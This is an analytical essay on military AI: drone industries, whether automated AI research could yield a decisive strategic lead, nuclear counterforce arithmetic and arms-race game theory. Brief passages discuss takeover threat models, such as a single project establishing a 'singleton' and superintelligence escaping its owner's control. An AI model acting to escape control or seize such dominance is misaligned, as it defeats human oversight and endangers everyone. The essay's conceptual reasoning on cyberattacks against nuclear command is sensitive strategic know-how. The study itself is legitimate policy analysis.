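Chinese industry is an obstacle to these plans. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market and more than 80% of the world market. The US military limits the use of Chinese parts in its weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". That figure can't apply to whole drones if the Pentagon is to buy them at $3,000, but American factory wages alone are roughly ten times Ukrainian wages. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved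 list still have Chinese motors, batteries or controllers, and Ukraine still uses Chinese parts too.

A Ukrainian company, SkyFall, and its British partner won the first round of the Pentagon's latest drone competition. Their drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points above the runner-up. It is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so it can resist jamming without AI guidance.

American firms can move fast on a small scale. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a drone called LUCAS, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. The company's engineers had copied the design from Iran's Shahed. It is not clear how many of the drones the company can build.

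### Three models of adoption

Branko Ruzic's article for the US Army War College compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western forces prioritize legal oversight and proven reliability, and typically take five to ten years to turn an idea into a weapon in service. Russia sends imperfect weapons to the front and changes them within weeks. China, in his account, combines a strong commercial industry with state direction and a tolerance for risk. He treats Ukraine separately because its system of volunteers, small firms and engineers working beside the troops depends on a threat to the country's existence.

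Ruzic's main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers had counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, often on equipment worth millions. Russia claimed that 77.7% of them hit, which would mean each hit cost at most about $45,000. If only a quarter had hit, each would have cost at most $140,000. The Lancet was clearly good value, but these figures do not show how much of its success came from AI, or that sanctions improved it. Ruzic concedes that the supply of smuggled Western parts was unreliable and that quality suffered.

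Scharre has less evidence for his account of China. He infers it from exercises, official papers and industrial policy, since outsiders can't see how the Chinese military makes these decisions. One of his sources, a writer in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, wants to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review. That is a statement of intent, and other Chinese officers have complained about poor data and weak testing in their own forces. Nobody has shown that the Chinese military adopts AI faster than the American one, which leaves a large gap in Scharre's argument as it applies to China.

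In September 2026 Horowitz wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* that American units had reportedly done badly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany. The United States had the best AI laboratories in the world, but the Ukrainians had spent years fighting with drones. Soon after those reports, news came that the US Army would phase out one of its specialised drone units.

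## Theoretical arguments: whether a lead in AI could become decisive

A lead of a few months in AI models looks far too small to settle a conflict between great powers, and armed forces may lose much of that lead by adopting the models slowly. Most people who expect AI to give a decisive strategic advantage would probably agree about today's models, but they argue that the lead would no longer be small once AI could do AI research.

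### The argument in four premises

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines could design a more intelligent one and leave people far behind. Nick Bostrom built on this idea in *Superintelligence*, arguing that much would depend strategically on the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. The first project would probably finish before any rival had begun if the takeoff took days or weeks, but several projects might go through it at the same time if it took years. A project that finished far enough ahead could establish a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

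Recent versions say more about the steps in between. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a small lead that grows quickly once one group automates AI research. The leader then interferes with its rivals' AI projects and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". The argument has four premises:

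1. AI becomes able to do AI research with little or no human help.
2. The first state or company to reach that point pulls further ahead of its rivals.
3. It turns better AI into superior weapons, or into an economy that outproduces everyone else's.
4. Its rivals cannot copy it, sabotage it or deter it in time.

If all four premises hold, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. As a hypothetical example, someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion 0.7⁴, or 24%. Someone who agreed about the first three but gave the last only 5% would give the conclusion less than 2%. Two people can therefore agree about the future of AI and still disagree widely about its military result.

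### Can AI do AI research?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. If one AI system did world-class research at 100 times a person's pace and its owner made 10,000 copies, the copies would in theory equal a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that progress would be a million times faster, but they point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

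Experiments account for much of the difference between a million and ten. A new training method has to run on real chips, often for days or weeks, before anyone knows whether it works. By Amdahl's law, which also limited the gain from faster strike planning:

*largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that AI cannot shorten*

If experiments take up 30% of a project and AI cannot shorten them, the project becomes only 3.3 times as fast even if AI does the rest instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires experiments to take up 10% or less. Better researchers might choose smaller and more informative experiments, so the share could fall, but it will not reach zero.

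Research that AI did in 2026 supports part of the first premise. Mythos Preview, for example, needed little help from people to find its attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Cryptography is a different subject from AI, but much of the work in both consists of proposing an idea, writing the code and testing it. However, researchers took far longer to check the model's work on the AES cipher than the model took to produce it. A laboratory that has to check its results this way will still be limited by how fast people can work, however many copies of the model it runs.

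The trend in software tasks also points towards automation. If the length of task that models complete half the time kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow from 12 hours now to about 1,100 hours in three years, which is more than half a working year. But models would still fail at half of the tasks of that length, and someone would have to notice the failures. The evidence makes heavy automation of AI research quite likely, but the premise requires that people become unnecessary, and the evidence leaves open how soon that will happen.

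### Would a small lead grow?

A simple calculation shows why automation could matter so much. If the leader automates its research some months before its nearest rival, then by the time the rival does the same:

*lead in progress = speed-up × head start*

If progress speeds up tenfold, a three-month head start becomes a lead equal to 30 months of progress at today's pace, compared with only four and a half months if the speed-up is 1.5 times.

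Copying would shrink the head start. A rival that stole the leader's model after one month would be 10 months of progress behind instead of 30. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would largely stop, because few people would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. This is a good argument about leaks through gossip and job changes, but a weaker one about theft of the model's weights, which would still be files on a computer. Selling access to its best model would also expose a company to distillation, and keeping the model secret to prevent this would mean giving up the revenue.

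In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a RAND analyst, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. A country might then lead in writing software but only match its rivals in biology, and there might be no single moment when it leads in everything. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, takes the argument for a decisive lead seriously but expects current methods to produce a takeoff of months or years, which makes such a lead less likely. The second premise therefore depends on how much full automation would speed up progress, which nobody can yet measure.

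### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A state might also become dominant by growing much richer than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and calls its own conclusions tentative. At present an economy cannot simply manufacture more workers. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output to invest. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. One formula for this is:

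*output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

Y₀ is the initial output and k determines how fast output grows. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.02. The larger one at first grows by 4% a year and the smaller by 2%. The larger economy is 6 times the size of the smaller after 20 years and 26 times after 24 years. In year 25 the formula makes the larger economy's output infinite, so real growth would have to slow before then. If both economies had instead grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at two to one.

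Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely behave more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow such a bloc. Forethought thinks the United States might reach about 70%, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison only works for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States 73% of the total. One historical case is weak evidence for an increase that large.

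Forethought's most convincing objection is that technology spreads. American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to German factories than by leaving those factories idle, and Germany would then produce the new robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks a group of allies building on today's chip controls is the most likely to try this.

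More conventional models give much lower growth rates. RAND researchers used standard growth theory to compare a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them entirely. Growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher in the second world, which they treat as an upper bound. If only the United States gained that much, and grew by 5.8% a year while everyone else grew by 2%, it would need 30 years to go from a quarter of world output to half, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. Forethought's scenario requires output to double at least every couple of years, and Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

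### From designs to forces

The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant weapon design has to be manufactured in large numbers. If AI found a way to make drone swarms highly effective in combat, someone would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, on which people and organisations want different things. Integrating the drones into an armed force would take thousands more decisions. Fearon suspects that the largest military gain will go to whoever uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient.

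Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, imagines a space-based missile defence of about 100,000 interceptors and estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could carry out its whole plan in two to five years. To finish the interceptors in that time, the state would have to build and launch between 55 and 137 a day, and rivals would see the launches. At $10 million each, the interceptors would cost $1 trillion, roughly a year's entire American defence budget, so the plan depends on AI making them far cheaper.

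A defender of the argument can reply that AI would run the factories too, and that robots building robots would remove the shortage of labour, which could greatly shorten the delay. But mines, power stations and launch sites would still take time to build, and the first generation of robots would have to come from existing factories.

### Weisiger's objections

Weisiger, who doubted that cyberattacks could leave an enemy defenceless, also doubts that a superior intelligence would win wars easily. One of his reasons comes from game theory. When being predictable is dangerous, an opponent does best by choosing partly at random, which is called a mixed strategy. Suppose a brigade can attack along either of two equally good roads, and the defender has enough troops to block one. If the attacking commander tosses a coin, even the cleverest defender will guess right only half the time. Intelligence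 can help a commander find the best gamble, as the Germans arguably did in France in 1940, but it can't guarantee that the gamble succeeds. A new military AI might also have blind spots, and an enemy would have every reason to look for them.

Combat losses also limit how fast a force can fight. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each improvement in drones led to more jamming and netting. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, and firepower is now so great that no system survives for long near the front. A force with excellent AI would therefore keep losing the machines that run it, and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

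Weisiger's last objection is political. A lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq. He does not believe that AI could write any message that would persuade people to act against their core interests. Conquered people might resist more fiercely if they suspected they were reading AI propaganda.

A defender of the argument can reply to all three objections. Choosing a road by coin toss does not help the brigade if its enemy has enough troops to block both roads, or can see the column move and get there first. Shortages of equipment matter less if the leader can produce ten times as much as its opponent. Most of Weisiger's evidence comes from wars between forces with broadly similar technology, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare the advantage from superintelligence to the one the Conquistadors had over the Aztecs. That comparison is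 imperfect, because many thousands of local allies and smallpox also helped Cortés.

The reply to the political objection is that dominance may not require governing anyone. Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive if its holder is able and willing to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Destroying data centres is much easier than running a foreign country. But the leader would have to keep finding and destroying new data centres, and American air strikes on one launcher after another did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

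A country with a lead in AI may also lack the will to use it. Gwern argues in *Winning Arms Races* that reaching advanced AI a year or two before rivals is of little use if the winner then lets them catch up. The United States had a similar opportunity in the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union at first had no bomb and then had few means of delivering one. Some American officers favoured a preventive war, but President Eisenhower rejected the idea, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

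Weisiger's objections are strong against the claim that intelligence alone wins wars. They are weaker if the leader in AI also has far more factories and its opponent has no nuclear weapons.

### What a nuclear arsenal prevents

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country could not have held off a great power without a strong ally. Today, the United States, China and South Korea could not safely invade it even together, though their combined economy is many times larger. By the same reasoning, a country that outgrew the rest of the world through AI still could not safely invade Russia.

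A decisive advantage therefore has to remove the other side's second-strike capability. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways an attacker could do this. It could destroy all the other side's weapons at once, disable the command networks that would order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the other side launched.

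Pimpale makes the most detailed case that AI could help a state combine these. In peacetime most of a country's weapons sit in known places: silos, airfields, ports and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. Only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles from an attacker's submarines close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. The attacker would have to find the target's submarines at sea beforehand and intercept any missiles launched by surviving forces. All the technologies are known, and AI would make them cheap enough to build in the necessary numbers.

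### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of this plan. Radar hardly penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels far, but water layers distort it, ships add noise, and engineers design submarines to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and by steering underwater drones on constant patrol. The defending navy could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon also relays a suggestion that countries could move submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing just one could ruin the attack.

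Mobile launchers suit AI better, because finding a lorry in satellite pictures is a familiar kind of pattern recognition. Public parades even provide training images. The difficulty is that the lorry keeps moving after the satellite has seen it:

*area to search = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²*

A launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres 20 minutes after it was last seen. If it drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large. If satellites and AI find it again every two minutes, the area shrinks to about 3 square kilometres, provided the incoming weapon can change course. These figures assume open country, and a launcher that has to stay on roads is easier to find.

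The defender has cheap countermeasures, including tunnels, decoy lorries, movement under cloud and nets over roads. It could also shoot down satellites in a crisis. It can raise its alert level and send launchers and submarines out of their bases, which defeats the surprise attack Pimpale describes. But keeping more weapons on alert increases the chance of an accident.

### The arithmetic of 200 weapons

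Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker can destroy each one with probability *p*. If every success or failure is independent of the others:

*average number that survive = 200 × (1 − p)*

*chance that none survives = p²⁰⁰*

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, which would be an extraordinary success rate for a military operation, ten weapons survive on average. If each attempt is independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly one in 29,000. The attacker needs a success rate of about 99.65% against each weapon to have an even chance of destroying them all, and about 99.97% to have a 95% chance. Smaller arsenals are more exposed. With 20 weapons and the same 95% success rate, the attacker has a 36% chance of destroying them all.

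Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting. Firing four at one missile gives a 96% chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴), so the 44 can cover 11 missiles. Against ten surviving missiles with one warhead each, the chance of stopping all ten is about 66%, which leaves the attacker with a one-in-three risk of losing at least one city. The risk would be higher if the defender added decoys or put several warheads on each missile.

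Thousands of better interceptors would greatly improve the odds, but the defender could then use weapons that avoid interceptors altogether. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, bombs hidden in the enemy's country in advance, and Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

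### When failures are not independent

All these results depend heavily on the assumption that weapons fail independently, but weapons share bases, submarines and command networks, so they can fail together. In the table below, each weapon has the same 95% chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is always ten.

| How the 200 weapons fail | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
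|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 10 | 0.0035% |
| In 20 groups of ten, such as ten on each submarine | 10 | 36% |
| All together | 10 | 95% |

In the last row, the attack destroys everything 95% of the time and nothing the other 5%. Anyone who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the danger.

A cyberattack on command is the clearest example of a shared failure, because weapons that never receive an order to launch might as well not exist. If such an attack has a chance *c* of blocking every launch:

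*chance of no retaliation = c + (1 − c) × p²⁰⁰*

Even if *c* is only 10%, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.0035% to just over 10%. An attacker would therefore gain much more from a modest chance of disabling the whole arsenal than from a slightly better chance of hitting each weapon. Since language models are already good at finding and exploiting software flaws, disabling the whole arsenal may be the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence.

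A 10% chance of escaping retaliation would still be a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. Fearon adds that the loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored its network. Defenders can also reduce *c* by disconnecting critical systems from outside networks and using printed code tables that a hacker cannot reach. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses two more drastic measures: giving more people authority to launch, and "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Both make retaliation more certain after a successful cyberattack, but they also raise the risk of an unintended launch.

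Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If an attacker relies on one AI system to tell launchers from decoys, one mistaken rule could leave dozens of weapons intact. The attacker cannot find the mistake beforehand because it cannot rehearse the attack on the real target. An estimate of 99.97% would come from simulations, and a president who acted on it would risk losing several cities if it were wrong.

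A reliable disarming strike against Russia, China or the United States looks unlikely if the target has time to adapt, but a fast takeoff could remove that time. Winter-Levy notes that a network of undersea sensors or a vast missile shield would be visible while under construction, but a sudden improvement in the analysis of existing satellite pictures might not be. It is more worrying that the leader in AI could use such software to find hidden weapons before their owner realises that anything has changed.

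Even if nuclear deterrence holds, the country that leads in AI would still have a great deal to gain. Nuclear threats are believable only when a country's most important interests are at stake, which is why American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with much better AI could win wars fought through allies and proxies. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might no longer be able to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

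### Why a false belief could start a war

Governments act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and they may be wrong. Suppose a government is considering an attack on a rival's AI project. A simple version of its reasoning is:

*attack if q × r × L > C*

Here *q* is the government's estimate of the probability that the rival will gain a decisive lead without an attack, *r* is the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* is the loss if the rival succeeded, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *r* is 50%, the government attacks once *q* is above 40%. The formula does not include the true probability of a decisive lead, which could be zero.

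There are precedents for considering preventive action against a rival. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. In RAND exercises on responding to the arrival of highly capable AI, participants who believed such AI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though this would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

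Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state would not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through spying and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They think the great powers are already in this situation, and they recommend clear warnings and data centres far from cities to keep any clash limited.

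Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might not need to hit hundreds if the most advanced project depended on a few large data centres. Mazarr's stronger objection is that nobody knows exactly when a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each side would watch the other for an ambiguous signal and fear waiting too long. Deterrence of this kind depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas Cold War deterrence worked because neither could gain by doing so.

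Governments can also make an attack less attractive. In another chapter of the volume with Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller describes three approaches, each changing a different part of the formula. Hardening and dispersing AI facilities lowers *r*. In the example, cutting *r* from 50% to 25% raises the threshold for attack from 40% to 80%. Threatening retaliation raises *C*, but works poorly against untraceable sabotage. Reassurance can lower *q*. Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack at all. It could leave the expensive pioneering to American companies, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

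### Is the race worth running?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, rivals will see the leading project as a threat to their survival and may attack it. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and hurrying would leave less time to make it safe. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to win.

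They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. These invented payoffs to one country show the difference, with higher numbers better:

| Own choice, rival's choice | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Race while rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back while rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but in the trust dilemma it does best by holding back if its rival does too. With these numbers, a country in the trust dilemma should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race, so reliable inspections could keep both from starting.

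Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a first strike makes the conflict worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as loss of control. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint, which depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it.

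Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on effective inspections. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Mueller, are much less optimistic about controlling AI in general. Military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same equipment, so inspectors would have to see much that governments want to keep secret. A few enormous training runs may be easier to monitor than software already in use, but a rival could still conceal an important improvement in its methods.

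In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible. It does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down, and it does not depend on an agreement.

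Stronger networks and better-protected nuclear forces would be useful whether AI progressed quickly or slowly, and they would reduce both the gain from a sudden lead and the fear of one. The Rideout strategy would be least reliable in a very fast takeoff, when a rival's weapons might improve faster than anyone could build defences. Racing would not reliably protect a country then either, since it might lose the race, or win and then fail to control the AI it had built.
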